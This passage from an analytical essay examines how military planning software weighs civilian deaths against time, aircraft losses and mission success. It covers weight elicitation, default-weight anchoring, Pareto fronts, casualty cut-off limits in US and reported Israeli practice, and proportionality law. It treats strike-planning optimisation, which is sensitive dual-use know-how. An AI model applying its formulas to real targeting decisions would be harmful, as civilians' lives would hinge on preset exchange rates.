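With three criteria, SMARTER gives the top-ranked one a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61. If a commander ranks survival first, it gets this weight whether the commander considers it slightly or overwhelmingly more important than the rest. Both commanders ranked it first in both operations, so all four SMARTER weights on survival are 0.61. The commanders found SMARTER the easiest method, and knew that it conveyed the least about how much more one criterion mattered than another.

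The weights may also depend on the number a person starts from. In all four cases, survival got a larger weight with SMART than with Swing. Commander B's SMART weights for the first operation were 0.79 for survival, 0.16 for missiles and 0.05 for kills, which is what 150, 30 and 10 points would give. His Swing weights were 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26, close to what 100, 70 and 60 points would give. In SMART, a person starts at 10 points and works upwards, so they can make the top criterion as large as they like. In Swing, they start at 100 and work downwards, and may be reluctant to go very low. Virtanen and colleagues don't claim to know why the methods differed. They suspect that Commander B may have made a mistake with SMART and AHP, and neither commander had time to practise.

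The two commanders thought Direct and Swing weighting expressed their preferences best, and found AHP impractical. Direct weighting makes no reference to the ranges, so it is risky for anyone who doesn't already know them. Both commanders probably knew the ranges, since they had helped to develop the model.

The disagreement between methods didn't always change which plan ranked first. For Commander B's second operation, the top plan under all five methods was the one in which every group of aircraft launched its missiles at long range. The same four plans came next under every method, though their order varied.

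### Did the weights improve the plans?

For each commander and operation, one set of staff officers made a standard plan from the written intent alone, and different officers made a plan using the written intent, the commander's weights and the software. Experienced air force personnel then carried out each plan once in a simulator. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the standard plan, then the figure for the plan made with weights. The last column shows how strongly the commander agreed, from 1 to 5, that the operation had followed his intent.

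| | Own aircraft lost | Enemy aircraft lost | Missiles fired | Commander's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A, first operation | 2, 1 | 8, 24 | 13, 28 | 2, 4 |
| Commander A, second operation | 3, 0 | 24, 12 | 36, 18 | 2, 4 |
| Commander B, first operation | 2, 0 | 21, 12 | 38, 18 | 3, 5 |
| Commander B, second operation | 1, 0 | 7, 12 | 18, 18 | 2, 5 |
| Total | 8, 1 | 60, 60 | 105, 82 | |

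All eight plans protected the target on the ground. The plans made with weights lost one aircraft in total, while the others lost eight. They also used 23 fewer missiles and destroyed the same number of enemy aircraft. Own losses were lower in all four comparisons, as one would hope, since both commanders had given survival the largest weight. The commanders preferred the plans made with weights every time, without knowing which plans had used them.

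These results are encouraging, but a single run of each plan is weak evidence. People flew the simulated aircraft and made new decisions every 30 seconds, so a second run of the same plan could have ended differently. The article also doesn't explain why three of the four runs with weights have identical results: 12 enemy aircraft destroyed, none lost and 18 missiles fired. If all three results came from one simulation, the new method would have only two independent results instead of four.

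Different officers made the two kinds of plan, so the better plans may have come from better planners. The software may also have helped simply by searching through 2,041 plans, and weights chosen by someone else might have worked nearly as well. Testing this would require a third group of staff officers using the same software with default weights.

The ratings also have a weakness, because the commanders saw the losses and missile counts before judging whether an operation had followed their intent, and an officer is likely to approve of an operation that lost no aircraft. When Commander B judged the results, he emphasised destroying enemy aircraft and avoiding losses of his own, but in both operations all five methods had given saving missiles a larger weight than destroying enemy aircraft. Either his weights didn't capture what he wanted, or his view changed once he saw the results. He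 might have noticed the difference if he had seen some simulated outcomes before settling on his weights.

The commanders also had limited control over what they were weighting. After interviewing the commanders and a group of experts, the researchers had reduced ten possible objectives to three. These did not include protecting the ground target, which was the purpose of both operations. Both commanders agreed with the choice, but other people had decided how to score every plan before the commanders set any weights. Virtanen and colleagues expect this to be typical, because a staff seldom has time to build a model once an operation has begun.

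Harm to civilians wasn't a criterion either. The two commanders were willing to put numbers on aircraft and missiles, but the experiment didn't test whether they would do the same for civilian deaths, or whether the five methods' results would differ as widely if they did. Virtanen and colleagues call the test exploratory and don't claim that the results apply elsewhere.

### Time and understanding

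Users under time pressure can at least manage simple controls. In the MIT study, participants who could adjust priorities spent no more time replanning than those who couldn't, and didn't report being busier. Of all 30 participants, 87 percent thought the software was fast enough. But ticking a box is much easier than deciding how many minutes should count as much as one life. In the study by Forest and colleagues, where users set five sliders, planning could take up to 15 minutes and each search took 20 to 30 seconds.

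In Clare's analysis, participants who changed priorities more often over a whole mission tended to cover more ground, but those who made more changes each time they replanned tended to cover less. Making many changes at each replan may have left them too little time to watch the map, although the analysis shows only a correlation.

It is harder to establish whether users understand the settings. Almost all the participants at MIT said they knew how to carry out the changed orders. Yet one who could combine priorities complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Three of the 20 who could adjust priorities noticed that the software seemed to favour some over others, although the researchers had told them that all selected priorities had the same weight. Clare attributes this to a possible flaw in the software or its design. It could also happen without a flaw, because when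 two criteria have equal weights, one that varies much more between plans has more influence.

Users can work with a complicated formula if the software shows them what it does. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy had 34 volunteers, mostly graduate students, plan walking routes on the Moon. The formulas ranged from distance alone to one that combined an astronaut's energy use with the angle of the sunlight. The volunteers could move points on a route and see the formula's new total. To the researchers' surprise, the volunteers did better with the more complex formulas than with a simple one based on time. But they were given the formulas, and following a formula closely doesn't show that someone can judge whether its weights are right.

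Other interfaces let people express priorities without choosing numbers. Bruni and Cummings, whose work Clare reviews, let users rank the criteria for matching Tomahawk missiles to missions, and the software adjusted its weights to fit. This took fewer steps than a more manual method and produced results of similar quality. Playbook, by Miller and colleagues, offers a menu of ready-made "plays" for drones. This may suit officers, since Hanson and colleagues observed that people planning drone routes tend to think about tactical goals more than numerical optimisation. But users who pick a play accept trade-offs that its designers chose in advance.

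*Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* compares three ways of dividing a command-and-control planning task between a person and software. None was clearly best across the measures used, and the choice depends on what an organisation wants most, such as a lighter workload for its staff.

### Do users change the defaults?

An adjustable weight gives a commander control only if somebody considers adjusting it. Users may leave a default alone because they agree with it, are busy or assume that an expert chose it. They may also anchor on it, which means they start from the default and adjust too little.

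Even partial anchoring can decide which plan the software recommends. In the invented example of the missile launcher, with the other weights equal, the recommendation switches from the fast plan, A, to the less deadly plan, B, when the weight on civilian deaths passes 0.375. Suppose an officer would choose 0.45 if the box were empty. If the default is 0.25 and she moves only halfway towards her own view, she stops at 0.35 and the software recommends plan A. If the default is 0.55, moving halfway takes her to 0.50 and it recommends plan B. In both cases she has adjusted the weight and would probably say she chose it herself.

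The designers at MIT avoided sliders because they were concerned about anchoring. Clare and colleagues cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's explanation that people tend to adjust too little from a starting value. Participants could therefore choose only between on and off. This gave them no number to anchor on, but it kept the designers' values of 1.0 and 0.05 for everyone, and the experiment couldn't measure anchoring.

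The same experiment comes closest to measuring how often users leave settings alone. Participants who could combine priorities left them unchanged in about 65 percent of the sessions in which they opened the replanning screen, compared with about 33 percent for those limited to one priority. These figures don't show how strongly people stick to defaults, because the settings they left in place were often their own earlier choices. Participants also had less reason to change the settings in half of the missions, where the orders never changed. The gap between the groups mostly reflects how often a single priority stopped fitting the situation.

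There is more evidence that people rely too much on a tool's output. Cummings and colleagues reviewed earlier research, mainly in aviation, and write that people who no longer create routes themselves tend to become complacent and rely too much on the software. In an earlier study of space exploration, automated route planning improved speed and accuracy, but users were less aware of the situation. Participants in the mosaic warfare games also seldom questioned the forces that the software proposed. But accepting a recommended plan differs from accepting a default weight, because an officer might reject a bad plan without ever wondering which weight produced it.

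Cummings and colleagues recommend tools that let users vary the inputs and see how the solution changes. An officer who could see which input values change the recommended plan would be comparing two plans, and would have less reason to stay close to the displayed number.

None of these experiments shows how often officers keep the default weights in a real headquarters. A simple, direct test would be to give two groups of officers the same mission and tool, but set the default weight on civilian deaths to 0.25 for one group and 0.55 for the other. If the groups ended up with similar weights and chose similar plans, the default would matter little. If their final weights stayed far apart, the engineer who set the default would have influenced the choice of plan, even though every officer could have changed the weight.

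## Can a planning tool do without preset weights?

If a planning tool has no default weights, officers can't anchor on them. The tool can instead return every plan that can't be improved on one criterion without doing worse on another, and leave the choice to a person. Or it can set a limit on a criterion such as civilian deaths instead of weighting it. Both methods still require value judgments, and people make some of these before the commander sees a plan.

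### Dominance

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the plans that no other plan dominates. Software finds it by comparing plans on one criterion at a time, so it doesn't have to convert deaths into minutes.

In the example of the missile launcher, no plan dominates another, so all three are on the front. The commander then has to compare their results directly:

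| Choice | What the commander gives up | What the commander gains |
|---|---|---|
| B instead of A | 24 minutes and five percentage points of success | Five lives |
| C instead of A | 12 minutes and 0.6 aircraft | Five lives |
| C instead of B | 0.6 aircraft | 12 minutes and five percentage points of success |

The front doesn't depend on the ranges. Halving the range for deaths changed the winner under equal weights, but it doesn't change which plan is better on any single criterion. Plan D, which matched B except that it would kill 20 civilians, drops out because B dominates it, and including it doesn't affect the other plans.

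The choice of criteria still affects which plans the commander sees. If the designers leave out civilian deaths, plan A dominates both B and C, because it is the fastest and neither of the others loses fewer aircraft or is less likely to fail. The commander would see only plan A on the front, with no sign that there had been anything to decide. Adding criteria has the opposite effect, because a plan that is worst on everything important stays on the front if it is the best on something trivial.

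The front also depends on how designers measure each criterion. A front based on expected deaths, for example, can't show which plans carry a small risk of a disaster.

### Compromises that weights miss

A front can also include good plans that a weighted sum would never recommend, as Puustinen pointed out for aircraft routes. In the earlier example, the three routes' values for exposure and extra fuel, divided by ten, are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). No route dominates another, but no weights select the third.

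A weighted sum can reject a compromise plan whatever the weights. Suppose one plan has a penalty of 0 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, another has the reverse, and a compromise has 0.6 on each. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise always totals 0.6, while the better of the other two totals at most 0.5. The weighted sum values plans as if averages were available. Tossing a coin between the two extreme plans would give an average penalty of 0.5 on each criterion, but a commander carries out one plan once and would end up with one of the extremes. If the compromise had a penalty of 0.45 on each criterion, it would win whenever both weights were above 0.45.

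By limiting one cost, the software can find the plan that a weighted sum misses. If it caps the first cost at 0.6 and minimises the second, the cap rules out (1, 0), and the compromise has a lower second cost than (0, 1). The software can also judge each plan by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum. With equal weights, the compromise then scores 0.3 and the other two plans score 0.5. This method can find compromises that a sum can't, but it still needs weights.

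### A test with simulated units

*Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors* (Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty, 2023), a study funded by the US Army, compares a planner that uses weights with one that searches for the Pareto front. Both plan for simulated units in training exercises. Trainees learn little from an enemy that always does the same thing, so the researchers wanted plans that were sensible but varied.

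The earlier planner combined nine objectives, using weights set by hand for the situation. The comparison of routes used only three: short distance, time under cover, and time in the corridor assigned by the unit's orders. The unit moved from square to square on a grid, and more than 1,000 different routes tied for the shortest, at 15 moves.

With equal weights, the 30 best routes were nearly identical and stayed close to the shortest one. The next meaningfully different route ranked 987th and took 17 moves. Few people would read that far down a list. Although the weights were equal, distance in effect overrode the other two objectives.

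The Pareto search produced 30 routes, none of which dominated the others. Kewley and colleagues write that all 30 were useful. Many had middling scores under equal weights but balanced the three objectives reasonably well. "Useful" is the researchers' own judgment, and they don't report asking officers to choose from either list. The result shows that one set of weights can hide a wide range of options, but not that commanders make better decisions when they see the whole range.

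The weighted search was also at a disadvantage, because a list of the highest scores isn't designed for variety. A planner could instead repeat the search with many different weights. In a simpler test of finding good positions for one unit, this approach came closer to covering the whole Pareto front than either Pareto algorithm did. But someone has to guess which weights to try before knowing how the objectives conflict.

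Kewley and colleagues also give a reason for asking people to choose after they have seen the options. Experts adjust their priorities to the results they expect, so it is hard to fix weights in advance that reproduce their choices. Commander B in the Finnish experiment may be an example, because his weights didn't match what he emphasised once he saw the results.

### Fronts that are too long

The more criteria there are, the harder it is for one plan to dominate another, and the longer the front becomes. The growth is easy to calculate if each plan's results are random and the criteria are independent. Let $F_k(n)$ be the average number of plans on the front when there are $n$ plans and $k$ criteria. Then

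$$F_1(n) = 1, \qquad F_k(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_{k-1}(i)}{i}$$

If the plans are sorted from best to worst on the last criterion, the plan in place $i$ can be dominated only by the plans above it. It is therefore on the front if none of them dominates it on the remaining $k-1$ criteria, which has probability $F_{k-1}(i)/i$.

If the criteria are independent, the Pareto front for 1,000 plans contains about 7 plans on average with two criteria, 76 with four and 660 with nine, the number of objectives in the earlier Army planner. Real criteria are seldom independent. Longer routes usually burn more fuel, for example, and that overlap makes the front smaller. Criteria that conflict, such as speed and safety, make it larger.

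A commander can't compare 76 plans in a hurry, so somebody has to decide which ones to show. One obvious rule, choosing plans spread evenly along the Pareto front, requires a measure of how far apart two plans are, and so a decision about whether ten minutes is a bigger difference than two deaths. The tool then needs the ranges that the front had made unnecessary.

Kewley and colleagues had to change such a rule. In their simpler test, the best positions were on high ground and away from a friendly unit, but distances beyond a certain point earned no extra credit. A large flat area therefore contained many equally good positions, which a standard algorithm represented with a single point. The researchers changed the algorithm to favour positions that were also far apart on the map, and accepted some that fell slightly short of the Pareto front.

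That trade-off is sensible for a training exercise, where variety is the aim. Headquarters staff might care more about seeing plans that differ in who gets hurt, but neither version of the algorithm searches for such plans.

Finding the front can also take a long time. Dillenburger's problem of where to aim a bomb has only two criteria, and he found a shortcut for it. In his model, all aim points at the same distance from the target have the same chance of destroying it, so the software needs to keep only the point with the lowest collateral risk at each distance. It can then discard any of these that another point dominates. This took 37 minutes on the computer he used. A general-purpose algorithm took almost four hours, and checking every point on a fine grid took more than a week.

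Computers have become faster since 2012, but a person still has to choose one plan from the Pareto front. A staff planning the next day's strikes may have time to do that, but an air-defence system that reassigns its interceptors every second can't wait for a person to choose. It needs a rule for picking the plan, and somebody has to write that rule beforehand.

### Limits instead of weights

A limit gives the software such a rule for one criterion. In the missile launcher example, a limit of five expected deaths rules out plan A, and the software recommends B under equal weights. With a limit of six, the software recommends A instead, so raising the limit by one death raises the expected death toll by five.

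A limit is as much a value judgment as a weight, but it doesn't fix an exchange rate. With straight-line scales and fixed ranges, a weight equates a life with the same number of minutes in every mission. A limit's effect on time and the chance of success depends on the plans available. Here, keeping the limit at five instead of six adds 24 minutes and lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. In another mission, the same limit might add thirty seconds, or it might rule out the only plan that works. Software can show the commander this effect by repeating the search with a slightly higher limit.

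Deaths within the limit don't count against a plan unless they also have a weight. Suppose Plan E matches Plan B except that it takes 30 minutes instead of 36 and has five expected deaths instead of one. Both plans satisfy a limit of five.

| | Plan B | Plan E | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of five, no weight on deaths | 0.283 | 0.25 | E |
| Limit of five, equal weights on all four criteria | 0.225 | 0.25 | B |

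In the first row, time, aircraft and the chance of failure each have a weight of one third and deaths have none, so the software selects a plan that saves six minutes but leads to four more deaths. A designer who sets a limit on deaths and then drops them from the score, thinking the limit already deals with them, will get this result.

Limits also make small errors in the forecast more important. If the casualty estimate for plan A falls from six to five, its score under equal weights improves only slightly, from 0.175 to 0.1625. But under a limit of five casualties, the same change moves A from forbidden to first place. With that limit, anyone who wants A to go ahead has a strong reason to look for a lower estimate.

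A strict limit can rule out every option. Dillenburger found that in some of his simulated scenes, no aim point met the limit. The software then has nothing to recommend until somebody relaxes the limit or authorises an exception, so whoever sets a limit also has to decide who may exceed it.

### The non-combatant casualty cut-off value

For years, US forces had a rule of this kind, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value or NCV. Adams (2017), an article on US targeting law, defines it as the highest number of possible civilian casualties per target that a decision-maker has the authority to approve. A commander who expected more had to ask a superior, who could still approve the strike. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes several tiers, in which higher expected deaths required approval from a more senior officer. Military personnel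 often set the value using subjective assessments.

Defense Daily, an American trade newspaper, traced the history of the rule in 2021. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that four people near him were fighters. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who was then running the drone operations cell, said that US Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on numbers in advance. By his account, the purpose of these numbers, which later looked like a restraint, was to let commanders strike without arguing with lawyers over each case.

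The limit was 30 at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency, although Gersten said that a leader such as Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30. A single limit for all targets would have treated a low-ranking fighter and the head of al-Qaeda as equally valuable, so whoever set the limits was also deciding how much each target was worth.

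Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that a value of zero meant a strike had no chance of killing civilians. The newspaper reported in April 2016 that US forces had already become more tolerant of civilian casualties, but Defense Daily dates the change to the end of that year.

Gersten later became a deputy commander in the war against the Islamic State. When he wanted to exceed the limit, he called General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, and asked for a value of, for example, 15. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If other officers had the same experience, the approval step rarely stopped a strike, although having to call a general may have discouraged weaker requests.

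The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said the department had not found it "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero had gone far beyond what international law requires and had given the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended numerical limits, saying they force officers to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians, though the article gives no figures.

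Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch group PAX, objected that nobody compared predicted deaths with actual ones. When he worked on targeting in Iraq in 2003, planners used old census figures. The Pentagon replied that so many factors cause civilian casualties that it isn't practical to measure how well one estimation tool works. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, saying such measurements were needed because predicted and actual harm differed.

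A limit on expected deaths can't prevent a strike that kills many civilians if the estimate misses them. In March 2017, for example, a strike in Mosul targeted two snipers, but the bomb set off explosives in the building and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

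In 2022, the Pentagon began a broader programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former national security personnel also told her that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. That weakens the protection a cut-off value used to offer by sending risky strikes to someone more senior.

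Checks after a strike remain limited too. The Pentagon acknowledged that three strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Its investigators relied on intelligence, images and public reporting, and didn't visit the sites or interview anyone. A small office for civilian protection still exists, with a reduced budget and staff.

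### Reported limits in Gaza

News organisations have reported much higher limits in Israeli operations since October 2023. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the military had decided to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas operative. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, summarised their account for Fortune and cautioned that the sources were anonymous and Fortune could not verify what they said.

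The New York Times published a larger investigation that December, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The investigation found that immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100. In November 2023, the military halved the limit for low-level targets, but the rules remained far more permissive than before the war.

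The Israeli military disputes critics' conclusions from these reports. In 2024, it said that it attacks only military targets, follows the rules of proportionality, and doesn't strike when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful methods. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* says that the military denied the Times's allegations.

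Meyer and Reuters describe the limits as the military's decisions about what its officers could approve, and neither says that software enforced them. +972 and Local Call did report software elsewhere in the process, writing that a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Some people familiar with Israeli practice told The Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that automation had made the higher limits possible because it could quickly produce large numbers of targets, including low-level militants.

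The casualty estimates may also have been poor. According to the New York Times, the military often relied on a crude statistical model based mainly on mobile phone use, more than on extensive surveillance of a particular building. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says that Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count can't show whether officers knowingly used the full limit or misjudged how many people were inside.

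The New York Times also reported that the military removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day. Without a daily limit, the harm that the rules allow grows with the number of targets. Under a limit of 20 civilians per strike, fifty strikes could put 1,000 people at risk. If a planning tool had that per-strike limit but no weight on civilian deaths, it would score a strike expected to kill 19 civilians the same as an otherwise identical strike expected to kill none.

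## Does a preset weight take a moral choice away from the commander?

The claim that a preset weight takes a moral choice away from the commander is an argument in five steps:

1. Unless one plan is best on every criterion, software needs exchange rates between unlike goods, such as lives and minutes, to rank the plans.
2. An exchange rate that involves lives is a moral judgment.
3. The software contains that rate before the mission arises.
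4. The commander approves a plan without judging the rate.
5. Somebody else has therefore made the moral choice.

The arithmetic of weighted scores supports the first step. A tool can use strict priorities or limits instead, but these are also preset value judgments. The later steps are less certain because they depend on what kind of judgment an exchange rate is and how much the commander sees.

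### Are exchange rates moral judgments?

Some exchange rates have little to do with morality. If a planner would burn ten more pounds of fuel to shorten a flight by a mile, as in Puustinen's example, the main cost is money. A rate between deaths and minutes is a moral matter, and people who favour planning software agree. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), divide a decision into four tasks: listing the options, working out the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding what each result is worth. They would leave most of this to machines, since people estimate probabilities badly, but would have people decide what each result is worth, because that decision "puts a price on life".

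The other tasks may involve values too. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that 20 people are inside a building next to a target. If an analyst judges the building close enough to empty and records no occupants, the software's estimate of expected deaths falls from one to zero. No weight on deaths can correct this, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

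The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Planning software can do the same by keeping the 5 percent in its calculations, which gives one expected death. But somebody still has to decide that the 5 percent estimate is good enough to use.

Justin Biddle has applied Rudner's reasoning to software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Its designers choose which data to use and how to balance false alarms against missed cases, and judges may rely on the results when they sentence people. The designers of a casualty estimate make similar choices, so a commander who sets every weight herself still relies on other people's value judgments. Unlike a weight, however, a forecast can be tested against better evidence.

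### Values without a common scale

A commander's view may also be impossible to express as a number. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equal. She calls a decision between such options a hard choice. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, quote her description of these options as "in the same neighborhood of value" while differing greatly in kind.

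The missile launcher example shows how this differs from a tie. Plan A takes 12 minutes and has six expected deaths. Plan B takes 36 minutes, has one expected death and is slightly more likely to fail. Suppose the commander thinks that neither is better. If the plans were exactly equal, any small improvement to B would make it better than A. But when a staff officer finds a way to carry out B in 35 minutes, the commander still can't say that B is better, so the plans weren't equal.

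No single score can represent this judgment, because if A and B have the same score, a slightly faster B has to come out ahead. Software can come closer by using a range of weights and reporting no ranking when the winner changes within it. Suppose the weight on deaths can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.45, with the other weights equal. A wins below 0.375 and B wins above it. Making B a minute faster moves the switching point to about 0.366, still inside the range, so the tool still reports no ranking and the commander has to choose.

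Not everyone accepts that options can be on a par. One plan might be better without the commander knowing which. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with attempts to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, which assume there is a right answer to find. They contrast it with the view that human values have no common scale. Supporters of that view often want people to be able to refuse a system altogether. On a third view, the answer depends on the standards of a particular community. Dobbe and colleagues find all three incomplete. They accept that designers have to make unlike goods comparable before a computer can trade them off against each other, but want the people affected to debate the trade-off and to have a way to object.

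That proposal suits a hospital or a welfare office better than a war. The people living near an enemy missile launcher have more at stake than anyone else, and they have no way to object to an air force's settings.

If Chang is right, the engineer who enters a weight for deaths has no correct value to discover. Plans A and B could both be reasonable, but the choice between them would still matter to five people.

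### Proportionality

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks that may cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The *Joint Symposium* on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! explains that the rule covers incidental harm from a specific attack on a military objective.

In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It found the extreme cases easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. For cases between these extremes, the committee listed four questions that the proportionality rule leaves open, each of which corresponds to something in an objective function.

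| The committee's question | Corresponding part of a planning tool |
|---|---|
| What are the relative values of military advantage and harm to civilians? | Weights and ranges |
| What belongs in the totals? | Criteria |
| Over what time and area should one measure? | Time and area that the forecasts cover |
| How much danger must a commander's own forces accept to spare civilians? | Exchange rate between own losses and civilian deaths |

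The committee thought the answers might vary from case to case and with the values of the person deciding. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian harm against military advantage the same way. Even commanders might disagree with each other in close cases if their training or combat experience differed. The committee proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

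An engineer who writes an objective function answers these questions, knowingly or not. In *Proportionality in Military Force*, Bohrer and Osiel discuss three rival positions on the danger to a commander's own forces. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put the safety of soldiers first, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians of every nationality, and David Luban values all lives equally. With equal weights in the missile launcher example, losing one aircraft counts as much as ten civilian deaths. If a crew of two dies with the aircraft and the machine itself is worth nothing, each crew member counts as much as five civilians. The machine is worth something, so the real ratio is lower, but the formula doesn't show how much lower.

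Even a simple count of civilian deaths involves a moral judgment, because it gives every death the same weight. In *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake argue that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult. If a child's death counted double, a plan expected to kill four children would rank below an otherwise identical plan expected to kill six adults. With equal weights, the first plan would rank higher.

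### An evaluation by a person

Lawyers call proportionality an evaluation because nobody can look up the value of a military advantage. *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025) cites the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who calls it a "subjective evaluation" that depends on the circumstances at the time. A commander has to make the evaluation in good faith from the information available, even if that information later turns out to be wrong.

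The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that technical indicators can't replace the judgments that the law requires of people. It says this in observations attached to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that it commissioned from an outside researcher. The ICRC also accepts there that commanders may consult software, and notes that they have a duty to assess information from all available sources.

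*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, objects more broadly to the use of numbers. Dorsey argues that fixed arithmetic values cannot settle proportionality in advance, and that the judgment is meant to be difficult because so much depends on it. She sees AI-based software as the next step in a trend that includes casualty cut-off values. Her objection applies to a preset exchange rate at least as much as to a cut-off. It has less force against a tool that only estimates how many people a strike would kill, since a commander can't judge whether harm is excessive without some idea of how much to expect.

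The proportionality rule also determines only whether a particular attack is forbidden, while a planning tool ranks several plans that may all be lawful. A commander can correctly conclude that six deaths would not be excessive for destroying the launcher, and so satisfy the rule, when the formula has already ranked plan A above plan B.

Even the best possible weights would not turn the score into a legal test. The Lieber Institute article quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who writes that the proportionality rule "is not a balancing test". An attack breaks the rule only if the harm is excessive, and harm slightly greater than the advantage does not meet that standard.

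Commanders also have a legal duty, as Dorsey notes, to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and this duty bears more directly on the choice between plans. If the extra 24 minutes would make almost no military difference, the law may require plan B, or something like it, but if the launcher is about to fire, waiting may not be feasible. With equal weights, the tool treats 24 minutes as equal to eight deaths in both situations.

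### When the right rate changes

The Lieber Institute article gives an example of a target whose value differs between two battles. An enemy tank stands on a hill beside civilian homes. If it is holding up an advance by a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers, destroying it quickly brings a large military advantage, and the attack may be proportionate despite the deaths it would cause. If the battalion is instead dug in around a town and the tank is slowly approaching, the tank probably can't pin down the whole force. Destroying it then brings a smaller advantage, so the same expected deaths may be excessive.

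A tool with one preset value for a tank gives it the same value in both cases. Planners could still use numbers, since a staff could enter a new value for each mission. But somebody has to know that the value needs changing, and a tank looks the same on a target list in both battles.

Other changes do not affect the exchange rate. In another of the article's examples, a drone is about to strike an enemy leader on a rural road when he stops to pick up a hitchhiker. The commander has to reconsider because the forecast has changed from no civilian deaths to probably one. Software could account for that change with its existing weights if somebody entered the hitchhiker's presence in time.

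Minutes are especially hard to value in advance because their worth depends on what will happen in them. The article gives the example of a mobile launcher for hypersonic missiles, which a commander would want to strike before it fires or moves. If the launcher will be ready to fire in half an hour, the minutes just before that matter far more than the minutes after. But on the straight-line scale, every minute from the first to the sixtieth counts the same.

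A better formula would replace minutes with the factors that make them matter, such as the probability that the launcher fires and the number of people its missile would kill. A commander could more plausibly approve a standing exchange rate between deaths from the missile and deaths from the strike. That rate would still be a moral judgment, but it wouldn't change just because a launcher had broken down.

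### Orders also fix values in advance

Commanders have never chosen all their own values. Rules of engagement limit when they may use force. A superior can order a unit to hold a bridge despite almost any losses, or forbid attacks near a hospital, long before anyone knows the details of the fight. If these constraints don't take moral choice away from a commander, it is unclear why a preset weight would.

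DeWees and colleagues go further. They want commanders to state their trade-offs precisely, in advance if necessary, so that subordinates and even machines can act quickly without asking. They think a model of these trade-offs would reflect a leader's values better than the most carefully written rules of engagement or statement of intent. The Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since one commander's weights didn't match what he emphasised after seeing the results. Still, this is a serious reply to the argument, because a weight that a commander sets in advance is still the commander's choice when the software uses it later.

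The reply works for weights that come from the chain of command. A general who signs an order that values one expected death at 20 minutes of delay has made a decision within her authority. Her subordinates know about the order and can protest, ask for an exception or explain why the rate makes no sense for a particular target. If the rate is indefensible, a court or a parliament can ask her about it.

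An engineer who enters 0.25 four times so that the software will run has made no comparable decision. He may not know that these weights, combined with ranges of 20 deaths and 60 minutes, make one death count as much as three minutes, and nobody gave him the authority to set that rate.

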